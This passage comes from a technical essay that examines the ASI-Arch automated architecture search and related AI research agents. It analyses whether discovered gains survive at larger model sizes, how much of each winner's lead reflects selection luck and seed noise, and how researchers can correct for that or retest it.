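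The comparison is weaker evidence on whether ASI-Arch's ideas are better. If both systems made exactly 120 attempts, ASI-Arch had about 45 valid designs to choose from and OpenEvolve had 10. The best of 45 will usually beat the best of 10 even when the designs are equally good on average. ASI-Arch also used more compute for the same number of attempts, because it had more valid designs to train and makes extra calls to the language model to review, debug and analyse its work. Each result also comes from a single run.

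ASI-Arch had help that a general-purpose program lacks, including a store of ideas from papers on linear attention. Human experts don't have to compile that store. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compile one instead, a run of 120 results ended with a slightly higher best score than a run with the original. But a search baseline should have access to the same store, because otherwise we can't tell how much of the performance comes from the search and how much from the ideas in the papers.

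### Tests that would settle the two questions

Researchers could test whether the new designs are better by trying the same range of learning rates on ASI-Arch's five finalists and the strongest human designs, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet-2. They would then train each design with several seeds, both with equal tokens and with equal compute. A new design that wins under both conditions has beaten its baseline. One that wins only with equal tokens learns more from each token but needs more compute, though it could still be useful when text is scarce.

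Comparing the full ASI-Arch with a version that isn't given its earlier results would test whether the search is better than random sampling. Both versions would use the same language model, literature store and debugging tools, and both would stop at the same total compute, including failed runs. At between five and six GPU-hours per candidate, five runs of each version with 120 candidates per run would take about 6,800 GPU-hours, a third of what the original project used. The comparison is worth this much compute because random sampling was also hard to beat for older architecture searches.

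Every run would also give the result at each smaller budget, so the same data would show how the gap between the two versions changes with compute. If the gap widens in the full system's favor, that system is learning from its experiments. The analysis and memory add nothing if the gap stays at zero, in which case extra compute only produces more guesses.

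## Whether gains found in small models survive in large ones

A design that beats a strong baseline at 20 million parameters is not yet very useful, because the models people rely on are thousands of times larger. Searches test small models to save compute. Training one ASI-Arch finalist at 1.3 billion parameters took about a thousand times as much compute as testing one candidate at 20 million, assuming six operations per parameter per token. With the same compute, a search at the larger size could have tested about two candidates instead of 1,773.

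A discovery-scaling claim based on small models assumes that a steady share of the discoveries will transfer to large ones. That share may fall during a search if the program gradually adapts to its small test, so that later discoveries transfer less often than early ones. A plot of discoveries against compute that is straight at 20 million parameters would then flatten out at useful model sizes.

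### How a gain can disappear

Some designs lead early in training and then fall behind. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers and found that their loss curves could cross several times late in training, as the learning rate came down. A search that stops its runs early will tend to pick designs that learn quickly at first.

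Other designs give a small network something that a larger one learns without help, or just more parameters. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues tested gated linear units, which let one signal control how much of another passes through. In the smallest models, these units lowered the loss by 0.12 compared with a standard Transformer, the usual architecture for language models. In the largest, at nearly 3 billion parameters, the two losses were equal. The smallest gated model also had more parameters than the standard one, 26 million compared with 16 million, but the largest gated model did not.

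A gain can also depend on settings that suit only small runs. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, and it may fall faster for one design than for another. If researchers reuse the small model's settings in a large model, a good design can appear to stop working.

However, a smaller gap in loss does not always mean that a gain is vanishing. Suppose the baseline follows the usual law, L = L∞ + A / C^α, and a new design lowers A to A′ without changing anything else. The speed-up is the compute that the baseline needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute that the new design needs. Here it equals

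(A / A′)^(1/α)

which is the same at every scale. The gap in loss is (A − A′) / C^α, which shrinks as compute grows even though the design saves the same share of compute as before. If the design also changes α, the speed-up itself rises or falls with scale. A design with a low A′ and a low α wins the small tests and loses the large ones.

### ASI-Arch's designs at two sizes

Xu and colleagues list the training loss at both 20 million and 340 million parameters for 100 of the 105 designs. On average, these designs' losses were 0.164 below Gated DeltaNet's at the smaller size and 0.050 below at the larger size, so the average lead shrank by 70%. The lead shrank for 99 of the 100 designs.

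Some of this shrinkage is normal, because Gated DeltaNet's own loss fell from 4.57 to 3.48 between the two sizes. With a constant speed-up and no floor under the loss, the leads would have shrunk by about 24%. With a floor of 1.9, the value that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used for its own small models, they would have shrunk by about 41%. They actually shrank by 70%, so the speed-up must have fallen too. With typical exponents for these two kinds of curve, the speed-up was roughly 2 for the smaller models and between 1.3 and 1.4 for the larger ones. This conversion is rough because both curves assume a better balance between parameters and training text than ASI-Arch's runs had.

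The order of the designs also changed. FusionFeedback-MixNormNet had the largest lead at 20 million parameters, 0.261, but came 85th at 340 million with 0.032. HybridGateFlow rose from 24th to first, although its lead shrank from 0.203 to 0.077. The rank correlation between the two sizes, which would be 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.43. If the leads roughly follow bell curves, about 65% of pairs of designs have the same order at both sizes, compared with 50% by chance.

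Most of that correlation comes from the weakest designs, as this table shows.

| Designs, by lead at 20 million parameters | Average lead at 20 million | Average lead at 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| Best 25 | 0.220 | 0.056 |
| Next 25 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Next 25 | 0.153 | 0.052 |
| Last 25 | 0.095 | 0.033 |

The small test identified the worst quarter of designs well but was nearly useless for ranking the rest. The ten best designs at 20 million parameters had an average lead of 0.051 at 340 million, practically the same as the average for the whole group. Only one of them stayed in the top ten, which is what chance would produce. FusionGatedFIRNet, the best finalist at 1.3 billion parameters, ranked 68th at 20 million and would have been dropped if the team had advanced only the 50 designs with the lowest loss.

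The list leaves out the designs that failed at 340 million parameters (about 45, according to the revision), so the average lead for all the designs the team retrained was probably below 0.050. But the correlation might well be higher than 0.43 across all 1,773 candidates. The team had already discarded most of the weak ones, and a small test separates good designs from bad ones more easily than good designs from slightly better ones.

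The result also depends on the baseline. Gated DeltaNet's lead over the older DeltaNet grew from 0.007 to 0.029 between the two sizes, so the discoveries' average lead over DeltaNet fell by only 54%. Each baseline figure seems to come from a single run, so an unlucky run would shift all 100 leads.

### Why the leads may have shrunk

The larger models also received less training relative to their size. Models of both sizes trained on a billion tokens, so the small ones saw about 50 tokens per parameter and the larger ones about 3. A common rule of thumb for using compute well is 20. The larger models were therefore still early in training, and these results don't show how the designs would compare after adequate training.

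In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best optimizers' speed-up rose when a model of a given size trained on more text, but fell when the model got bigger. ASI-Arch's second test used bigger models and less text per parameter, so if architectures behave like optimizers, both changes would have reduced the lead. The lead might shrink less in the same comparison at 20 tokens per parameter.

The learning rate may be an even simpler explanation. Xu and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0003 at every size. Wen and colleagues found that the best rate for a Transformer with 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 27 times as high, with the same optimizer and the same number of tokens per step. The two architectures differ, but small networks generally need higher rates than large ones, so ASI-Arch's rate was probably furthest from ideal in the smallest models. A new gate or path that only helped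 a network learn when the rate was too low would have beaten the baselines by a wide margin at 20 million parameters and by less at 340 million. Retraining ten of the designs and both baselines at four or five learning rates would test this with little compute.

The results for accuracy differ from those for loss. The designs' average lead over Gated DeltaNet on seven benchmarks rose from 1.08 points at 20 million parameters to 1.35 at 340 million. Part of the lead at the larger size comes from selection, because the team kept only designs that beat Gated DeltaNet at that size. Accuracy at the small size also did not predict which designs would do well at the large one. The ten designs with the highest accuracy at 20 million parameters had an average lead of 1.35 points at 340 million, the same as the whole group's. Each score at the small size is based on 3,500 questions, so its sampling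 error is up to 0.8 points, which is large compared with the standard deviation of about 1 point among the designs' scores.

### The finalists and other model families

At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists' average accuracy was 0.77 points above DeltaNet's on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 points above it on six new ones. This drop gives little reason to suspect that the search overfit to its benchmarks, because Mamba2, a human design that ASI-Arch had no part in, shows a larger one. Mamba2 was 0.71 points above DeltaNet on the old benchmarks and 0.13 below it on the new ones, so the new benchmarks may simply favor DeltaNet. The finalists' lead over Mamba2 was larger on the new benchmarks (0.42 points) than on the old ones (0.06).

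It is unclear how long the finalists trained. The revision gives 15 billion tokens, or about 12 per parameter, which fits its count of 30,000 steps. *ASI-Evolve*, by Xu and colleagues, reports the same scores but gives 100 billion tokens, or about 77 per parameter. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity of 16.84 fits the longer run better, since the model reached 16.27 after 100 billion tokens in *Building AI Research Teams*. The difference matters because a lead that lasts through 77 tokens per parameter is much more likely to be permanent than one measured at 12.

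Xu and colleagues also tested whether the ideas behind the 105 designs would help other kinds of network. ASI-Arch turned the designs' common features into general rules about gates and routing, then applied them to three model families at 340 million parameters. GLA's average accuracy rose by 2.05 points to 47.60. Mamba2 gained 0.35 points from a starting accuracy of 47.84, and HGRN2 gained 0.14 from 47.67.

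The large gain came in GLA, which started two points behind Mamba2 and HGRN2 and ended almost level with them. The rules may therefore have given GLA something the other two already had. That is useful to anyone working with GLA, but it is weak evidence that the rules improve the best existing designs, because the other gains, 0.14 and 0.35, are small and each comes from a single selected variant.

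### Do optimizers lose their advantage?

The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, and many papers have claimed that a replacement trains models up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests of how such gains change with model size. They tuned each optimizer separately at sizes up to about 500 million parameters, then extrapolated from those results to choose its settings at 1.2 billion. Tuning just the learning rate in one widely copied AdamW recipe made training twice as fast, which means that much of the claimed advantage came from comparing replacements with a poorly tuned AdamW.

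Part of the advantage was real, but it shrank as models grew. The best new optimizers, including Muon, update a whole matrix of parameters together, while AdamW updates each parameter separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Lion, an optimizer found by an earlier automated search, fell further behind AdamW as the models grew.

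Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. They tuned Muon and two similar optimizers at 190 million parameters, then adjusted the settings by fixed rules as the models grew. The speed-up stayed near 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the same settings at every size, the speed-up quickly disappeared.

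The most likely source of the disagreement is weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Qiu and colleagues reduced it in proportion to the network's width and found that this mattered for Muon about as much as getting the learning rate right. Wen and colleagues had concluded from models of up to about 500 million parameters that only Muon's learning rate needed to change with size. They checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW, but not for Muon. Qiu and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point, because they tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay in their larger models for all four optimizers and found no better settings. However, Wen and colleagues covered a wider range of training lengths, and neither team tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

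Muon's later history also counts against a rapid decline. It became known in 2024 by setting records in an informal contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Within about a year, the Chinese company Moonshot had used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, even though such a contest seems very likely to reward tricks that work only on small models. Moonshot probably wouldn't have risked such an expensive run on an optimizer it expected to be worse than AdamW. Kimi K2 doesn't show how much compute Muon saved, because measuring that would take a second full run with AdamW. Many other record-setting tricks were also never used outside the contest.

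### Small tests can also miss good designs

Some gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced, in models of up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two scaling curves gives a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. If the curves had crossed at a slightly larger size, a search at 20 million parameters might have rejected the Transformer.

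The Transformer was an exception. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position, gave less than twofold speed-ups. When they removed four of the later improvements together, the slope of the Transformer's curve hardly changed, so small models gave a fair idea of how much those improvements helped. The designs ASI-Arch found mostly rearrange gates and convolutions, so they look more like these modest changes than like the move to the Transformer. The main danger of testing such designs in small models is therefore overrating them.

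Gains also overlap. The separate speed-ups that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to 21.7x, but combining all the changes gave only 7.9x. Even if 50 of ASI-Arch's discoveries transferred perfectly, a laboratory could not expect 50 separate gains, especially since so many adjust the same gates.

Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that the best architecture can depend on model size. They trained more than 100 models with up to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, performed about as well as the standard Transformer at the smallest size and clearly worse at the largest. Performer, an early linear attention model, improved especially slowly as it grew. Moving from about 220 million to 740 million parameters lowered the standard Transformer's loss by 0.14 and Performer's by 0.07.

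Still, the broad order was stable. Among nine of the architectures, the same three had the lowest losses at the smallest size and at about 700 million parameters or the nearest equivalent, and Performer had the highest loss at both. The order changed in the middle, where differences in loss were small. This matches the ASI-Arch results, in which the small test could pick out weak designs but could not rank the good ones.

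### When small runs predict large ones

The best evidence for small tests concerns training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text, with 100 tokens per parameter at every size. They then measured how often the collection that produced the better of two small models also produced the better model at a billion parameters. With models of 150 million parameters, this happened about 80% of the time, although each used about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. Eight methods of fitting curves to results from several small sizes did no better than ranking the collections at one size.

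An 80% success rate is much better than the 65% or so for ASI-Arch's designs, but ASI-Arch had the harder task. Its larger models were 17 times the size of its smaller ones, rather than 7 times, its designs had already passed one filter, and changing the data often makes a bigger difference than rearranging gates. Both studies share a problem with benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models are little help in predicting later results on BoolQ, and that HellaSwag, Social IQA and WinoGrande become informative only above a certain amount of compute. These are four of ASI-Arch's seven tests, which helps explain why accuracy at 20 million parameters had no predictive value. For several benchmarks, the probability that a small model gives to the right answer was a better guide than whether it chose that answer. A search could record this probability with almost no extra compute.

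A search by Meta shows that small tests can be worth using even when many gains don't last. In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to improve the training of a 185-million-parameter language model. One version of the search tried every idea on the full training text. The other tried ideas on 2% or 5% of the text, retested the promising ones on other small samples and then on two samples of about 10%, and used the full text only for ideas that passed these tests. Both versions used the same total GPU compute.

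| Search | Full training runs | Candidates at least 1% better than the baseline | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text from the start | 70 | 0 | 0.92% |
| Small samples first | 39 | 13 | 2.48% |

Two thirds of the screened candidates still fell short, but the short tests let each search make 100 proposals instead of 14. The results are good evidence that gains transfer to longer training, but not that they transfer to larger models, because model size stayed the same.

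Peng and colleagues changed the model size in a search for reinforcement learning algorithms, and the gain disappeared. The best improvement with a model of 1.5 billion parameters was 32%, or 15 of 408 programming problems solved instead of about 11. With 3 billion parameters, it was 6.6%. On 632 new problems, the best candidate solved 23.10%, slightly less than the unmodified algorithm's 23.26%.

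Several automated searches report gains that held at much larger sizes. In *Building AI Research Teams*, the lead found at 150 million parameters lasted to 1.3 billion. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, by Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), AI agents combined standard components into models with only millions of parameters, and the best designs were then scaled up. At a billion parameters, all 14 resulting architectures did better than Llama 3.2, a widely used human design, and the two that the paper highlights were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate on benchmarks. This jump in size is larger than ASI-Arch's first one, and the result is more consistent. Transfer may be easier here than for newly invented mechanisms, because the agents were arranging parts already known to work at large scale. Agents in the same project also set a record on a benchmark based on Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*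 program, but they did so under a fixed time limit, which doesn't test transfer.

*ASI-Evolve* used a proxy even further from the final goal. It searched for better ways to clean training text by having a language model grade 50 cleaned documents for each method, without training any models. Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Average accuracy on 18 benchmarks was 44.13 with the cleaned text and 40.17 with the original. This is a substantial gain at a realistic scale, but nearly 90% of it came from four multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on the original text did hardly better than guessing. The cleaned text may have helped the model do better than guessing on tests where a larger model would do so anyway. A second run at 10 billion parameters would show whether the advantage lasts.

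### How many sizes a paper should test

Testing a gain at one larger size can show that it survived, but not whether it is still shrinking. Three sizes can show whether the speed-up is steady, and a fourth lets researchers check a forecast made from the first three. Four is therefore a sensible minimum for a paper that claims its discoveries will matter in large models. The sizes should cover a wide range, such as 20 million, 80 million, 320 million and 1.3 billion parameters. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, each step up takes 16 times as much compute, so the three smaller runs together use less than 7% as much compute as the largest.

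Testing more model sizes won't help if the settings are wrong, as the dispute over Muon shows. The researchers should retune the learning rate and weight decay for both the new design and the baseline at the two smallest sizes. They should use the pattern to choose settings for the larger sizes, and check a few values on either side. They should also train one of the middle sizes for several times as long, to separate the effect of size from that of training length. The results are easiest to compare as a speed-up at each size.

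Testing a few finalists this way shows whether the best designs transfer, but not how many of the others do. To support a claim about the number of discoveries, the researchers should also retrain a random sample of them at the second or third model size. Comparing early discoveries with late ones would then show whether the share that transfers fell as the search went on.

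## How much of the best result is luck from many trials

Luck, rather than model size, explains some of the drop in score between a small test and a larger one. A search promotes the designs with the highest measured scores, and every measured score is partly luck. When researchers retrain a winner, its score usually falls because the same good luck is unlikely to repeat. Searches that try more candidates tend to have luckier winners, so luck alone can make results improve with compute.

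### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose N candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each measured score is the true value plus noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that one score is less than t standard deviations above the true value is Φ(t), the area under the bell curve to the left of t. The chance that every score is below that level, and therefore that the best one is, is

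Φ(t)^N

The selection effect is the average best score under this distribution. For large N, it is somewhat below σ√(2 ln N), which grows very slowly with N.

| Worthless candidates tested | Selection effect, in standard deviations | Apparent gain if σ is 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,773 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

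The last column uses the largest likely sampling error in the accuracy scores at ASI-Arch's exploration scale. With that much noise, the best of 1,773 designs with no real advantage over the baseline would typically appear 2.7 points better than it.

Even when no design is better than the baseline, the best score rises smoothly with the number of trials. Beyond about 100 trials, each doubling adds roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the best score plotted against the logarithm of the number of trials is nearly a straight line. Researchers could therefore fit a curve to the first 100 trials and forecast the best score from the next 1,000 quite well. OpenAI's successful forecast was strong evidence for its scaling law because the company predicted the loss of one particular model, but a successful forecast of the best of many noisy scores is much weaker evidence.

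Repeating the whole search doesn't show how much of the best result is luck. Xu and colleagues ran ASI-Arch twice more, for 120 results each, and the best fitness totals were 2.52 and 2.43. They conclude that the upward trend was not an accident of one run. That is reasonable, but the best of 120 noisy scores varies by only about 0.4σ between searches, so two searches through worthless designs would also produce similar curves.

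### How large the noise is

How much luck matters depends on how large σ is compared with the gains. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in the random seed that set their initial parameters. The table shows how much the models' scores varied on four of the benchmarks that ASI-Arch uses, along with the sampling error, which is how much a score would vary if the test had different questions of the same kind.

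| Benchmark | Seed noise (standard deviation, points) | Sampling error, full test | Sampling error, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| PIQA | 0.41 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Social IQA | 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

ASI-Arch's small models answered only 500 questions per benchmark, so the last column applies to them. When two designs answer the same questions, some of the sampling error cancels out in the comparison, but less cancels for very small models because they are guessing on many questions. HyenaMAFR, the most accurate discovery at 20 million parameters, led Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 points at 340 million parameters on the full tests.

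ASI-Arch also uses these noisy scores to guide its search. It picks each new design's parent from the ten designs with the highest fitness, which depends partly on accuracy. A design with a lucky score could therefore stay in the top ten and pass its features on to many others.

A team can roughly estimate seed noise from a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models using ten different seeds and ten different orders of the training text. They found that benchmarks with a lot of seed noise also had scores that varied a lot near the end of a single run. Across the last 30 saved copies of one model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge spanned 1.7 points. A team can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of the last few copies.

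Heineman and colleagues also recommend replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. They divided the spread of scores among different models by the noise within a run. This ratio rose from 6.6 with accuracy to 44.8 with bits per byte on ARC-Challenge, and from 5.5 to 48.0 on Social IQA.

An average over many benchmarks varies less between training runs than the score on any one of them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training with three different sets of text. The average over ten benchmarks stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while the ARC-Easy score ranged from 73.8 to 75.1. Training from scratch with different random seeds would probably produce more variation, because these three versions shared the first 90% of their training.

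Some runs may not fit the bell curve. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes and reports that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. If a few runs score unusually well, keeping only the best score will produce a larger selection effect than the first table suggests.

The best available clue to seed noise in ASI-Arch comes from nine discoveries that have only four names among them. Xu and colleagues describe discoveries that share a name as similar designs. Among discoveries with the same name, the standard deviation at 340 million parameters is about 0.013 for loss and 0.32 points for average accuracy. These estimates are rough because they come from so few runs, and they probably overstate seed noise because the designs also differ a little.

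### Could 105 discoveries all be false?

Scientists often count a result as positive if noise alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. At that error rate, 1,773 worthless candidates would yield about 89 apparent successes, give or take nine. ASI-Arch reported 105, nearly all of which could be flukes if its test for success had that error rate.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the designs also had to pass a second test at a larger size, where luck in the first test would not help them. If 89 worthless designs each had a 5% chance of passing an independent second test, only about four or five would pass.

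ASI-Arch's actual tests were easier than that. A design only had to beat the baseline, which an equally good design would do half the time. In the second stage, it had to beat Gated DeltaNet on both loss and accuracy. Among 150 designs exactly as good as Gated DeltaNet, about 38 to 75 would do this by luck, depending on how closely the two measures are related. The reported 105 is well above that range.

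However, all 150 designs were compared with the same baseline result, which seems to come from a single run. Suppose that run was unlucky by one standard deviation on both loss and accuracy. A design no better than the baseline would then have an 84% chance of beating that run on each measure. If the two chances were independent, about 106 of 150 such designs would beat it on both, so one unlucky baseline run could account for the full number of discoveries.

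Luck could not account for the size of the leads. If the designs had passed by luck alone, they would lead by an average of about 0.017 in loss and 0.4 points in accuracy, using the noise estimates above. They actually led by an average of 0.050 and 1.35 points. For luck to produce the lead in loss, the baseline run would have to be almost four standard deviations worse than normal. Even if seed noise caused the whole spread among the 105 losses, which has a standard deviation of 0.017, the baseline run would have to be about three standard deviations worse.

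The leads at 20 million parameters averaged 0.164 in loss, which is even harder to explain by luck. If these designs were the luckiest 6% of 1,773 designs with no real advantage, seed noise would have to be at least 0.08, about six times the estimate from the larger models. Smaller models may be noisier, but probably not by that much. So most of the discoveries probably beat the baselines as Xu and colleagues trained them. Luck is a bigger problem for ranking the discoveries, because the differences among them are about as large as the noise.

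### Large gains repeat and small ones often don't

Repeating a run can help show how much of its gain was luck. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve existing scientific models. On DART-Eval, a DNA benchmark, the original run gained 6.1%, and three more runs gained 5.8%, 6.4% and 6.2%. On another benchmark, ATAT, the original run gained 0.8%, and the repeats gave 0.5%, 0.9% and −0.3%.

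A gain of several points can also disappear if the noise is large enough. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested ways to improve a language model by training it on its own answers. One method, which kept the model's most frequent answers, raised accuracy by 4.0 points with the first seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the next two. Another method, STaR, gained 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, so both methods would have looked successful if only the first seed had been used.

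*SERA* (2026) examined 78 experiments on coding agents, each with three seeds. Improvements in that field are typically 1% to 3%, and the paper concludes that many are within one standard deviation of the noise. It recommends at least three seeds and treats gains of less than twice the typical noise as preliminary.

### Winners chosen on three evaluations

Gideoni and colleagues show what happens when a search uses a test that is too noisy. They used independent sampling and two specialised search systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, to find a scaffold, which is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question. Each search scored its scaffolds on three runs through the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. They then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

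All three winners' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but a hand-designed scaffold lost only about 5 points. This scaffold, a majority vote, asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. It scored higher on the 2025 test than any of the winners.

The selection effect is large enough to explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a majority-vote score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs through the questions. With three runs, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. Each search tested roughly 50 scaffolds. If all 50 were equally good, the highest score would still overstate its scaffold's performance by 2.25 standard deviations on average, or about 5 points.

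The winners also scored lower when the researchers ran them ten more times on the original 2024 questions, so harder questions can't explain that drop. The repeats left no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

Scores from single runs on such short tests are very unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The problem was worst on tests of 30 or 40 questions. On a 30-question test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

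Gideoni and colleagues propose giving every scaffold a short test, then giving the best 20% a longer one. They estimate that this takes about half the computation of giving every scaffold the longer test. With this procedure and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling produced a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

### When longer searches seem to overfit

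Agents that build machine-learning models have a similar problem. The benchmark MLE-bench uses past competitions from the website Kaggle, in which a hidden test set decides who wins a medal. The agent chooses its final model by validation score, which it has usually been trying to raise throughout the search. Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026).

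Some of this gap would exist even if the agent had not overfitted at all, because choosing by test score favours models that got lucky on the test, and that luck counts towards the medal. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what a better selection method could gain.

The earlier explanation for why longer searches gave worse results was that agents gradually fitted their models to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead blame noise in the evaluation. Agents had been reporting their own scores, sometimes with bugs that inflated them. Candidates could also be scored on different random splits of the data, so a mediocre model could win because it had an easy split.

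AIRA2 splits the labelled data once and uses the same split for every candidate. The agents train on 80%, a separate program scores candidates on another 10% during the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final model. The agents never see the labels in either 10% portion. With this setup, longer searches continued to help. On average, AIRA2 would have ranked above 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours.

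This result partly supports the view that more compute will produce better research. It suggests that at least some searches stopped improving because of a faulty measurement that is easy to fix. But tripling the search time raised AIRA2's rank by only 1.6 percentage points.

### Has repeated testing done much harm?

In theory, reusing one test set many times can badly inflate scores. An agent could submit many sets of random answers, keep those that scored above average, and combine them by majority vote. Its score would rise even though it had learned nothing. With T submissions and n questions, this false gain can grow in proportion to √(T/n). Choosing the best of T models fixed in advance is much safer, because the false gain grows only with √(ln T / n).

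In real research, reusing test data has usually not led to serious overfitting. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order, so most of the progress was real. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little sign of serious overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

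*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) is about why research agents might also avoid the worst case. As its title suggests, the idea is that a result with a short description is unlikely to be overfitted. An agent can describe a change such as "double the learning rate" in a few words, and those words can't contain much information about individual test questions.

In the Scientist World research tasks, agents could test their methods on visible data as often as they liked. The researchers then froze each method and scored it on hidden data. When agents improved an existing method, Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.57 between visible and hidden scores, and only 8% of runs gained on the visible data but did worse than the original method on the hidden data. When agents designed a method from scratch, the corresponding figures were 0.69 and 5%.

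So most of the gains were real, at least in direction. The figures don't show how much a typical gain shrank, and a correlation of 0.57 is low enough that the order of the best runs could change considerably. The figures also come from only ten tasks.

Testing on new questions doesn't remove the effect of luck in training. A network with a lucky seed may really be better than other networks, and so do well on new questions too. Its design may still be no better than the baseline, and the only way to find out is to train the design again with a new seed.

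Luck can also come from the code. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had programs implement ideas for classifying data in tables, each several times from the same description. In one set-up, the code that won the selection was 0.38 points more accurate than new implementations of the same idea (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82). In another, where an agent did the coding, the gap was 0.45 points (0.05 to 1.12). With only faithful implementations counted, the agent's gap was 0.33 points, and it fell to 0.01 without one of the 31 tasks. The effect is therefore uncertain, but it is a reason to be careful about crediting an idea with everything its best implementation achieved.

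### Correcting a winner's score

If researchers know the noise, they can estimate how much of a winner's lead is luck. Let s be the standard deviation of the measured scores in a group of designs and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a design's true score is

group average + (1 − σ²/s²) × (measured score − group average)

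The best estimate of a design's true score is its measured score if there is no noise, and the group average if noise causes all the differences between designs.

OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter had the highest accuracy of the 105 discoveries at 340 million parameters, 2.48 points above Gated DeltaNet. The group's average lead was 1.35 points, s was 0.48 and σ was about 0.32. The factor in brackets is therefore 0.56, and the corrected lead is

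1.35 + 0.56 × 1.13 = 1.98 points

About half a point of the measured lead was probably luck. This correction depends on the rough estimate of noise. The corrected lead would be 2.3 points if σ were 0.2 and 1.7 if it were 0.4. The formula also doesn't correct for luck in the baseline's score, which could easily move every lead by 0.3 points in either direction.

Applying the same method to ASI-Arch's headline result at 1.3 billion parameters reduces the winner's lead. FusionGatedFIRNet scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet, while the five finalists averaged 0.56 points above it, with a standard deviation of 0.34. If the noise in an average over 14 benchmarks is between 0.2 and 0.3 points, as results from the smaller models suggest, FusionGatedFIRNet's corrected lead is between 0.65 and 0.83 points. That is about twice Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet, whereas the uncorrected lead is nearly three times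 as large as Mamba2's. The correction is rough because it is based on only five finalists.

### New seeds, untouched tests and complete records

Retraining the best candidates is better than correcting their scores with a formula. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that does this automatically. The agent trains a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. During the search, it labels any change smaller than the noise as inconclusive. At the end, it retrains the top few candidates with new seeds and accepts an improvement only if it is clearly larger than the noise.

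ASI-Arch could have trained its 50 best small designs five more times each, using about 1,400 GPU-hours, or 7% of the project's total. The baseline needs more repeats than any single candidate because luck in its results affects every comparison. With 50 candidates, a good rule is to give the baseline about seven times as many runs as each candidate (the square root of 50), which would have taken another 200 GPU-hours.

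The researchers should report only the new scores, not the lucky ones that got each design selected. If they also use the new scores to choose a winner among the finalists, luck will inflate the winner's score again, though by less. With ten equally good finalists and five new runs each, the winner would still look about 0.7 standard deviations too good. They can avoid this by choosing the winner first, then retraining it with more new seeds and scoring it on an unused held-out test.

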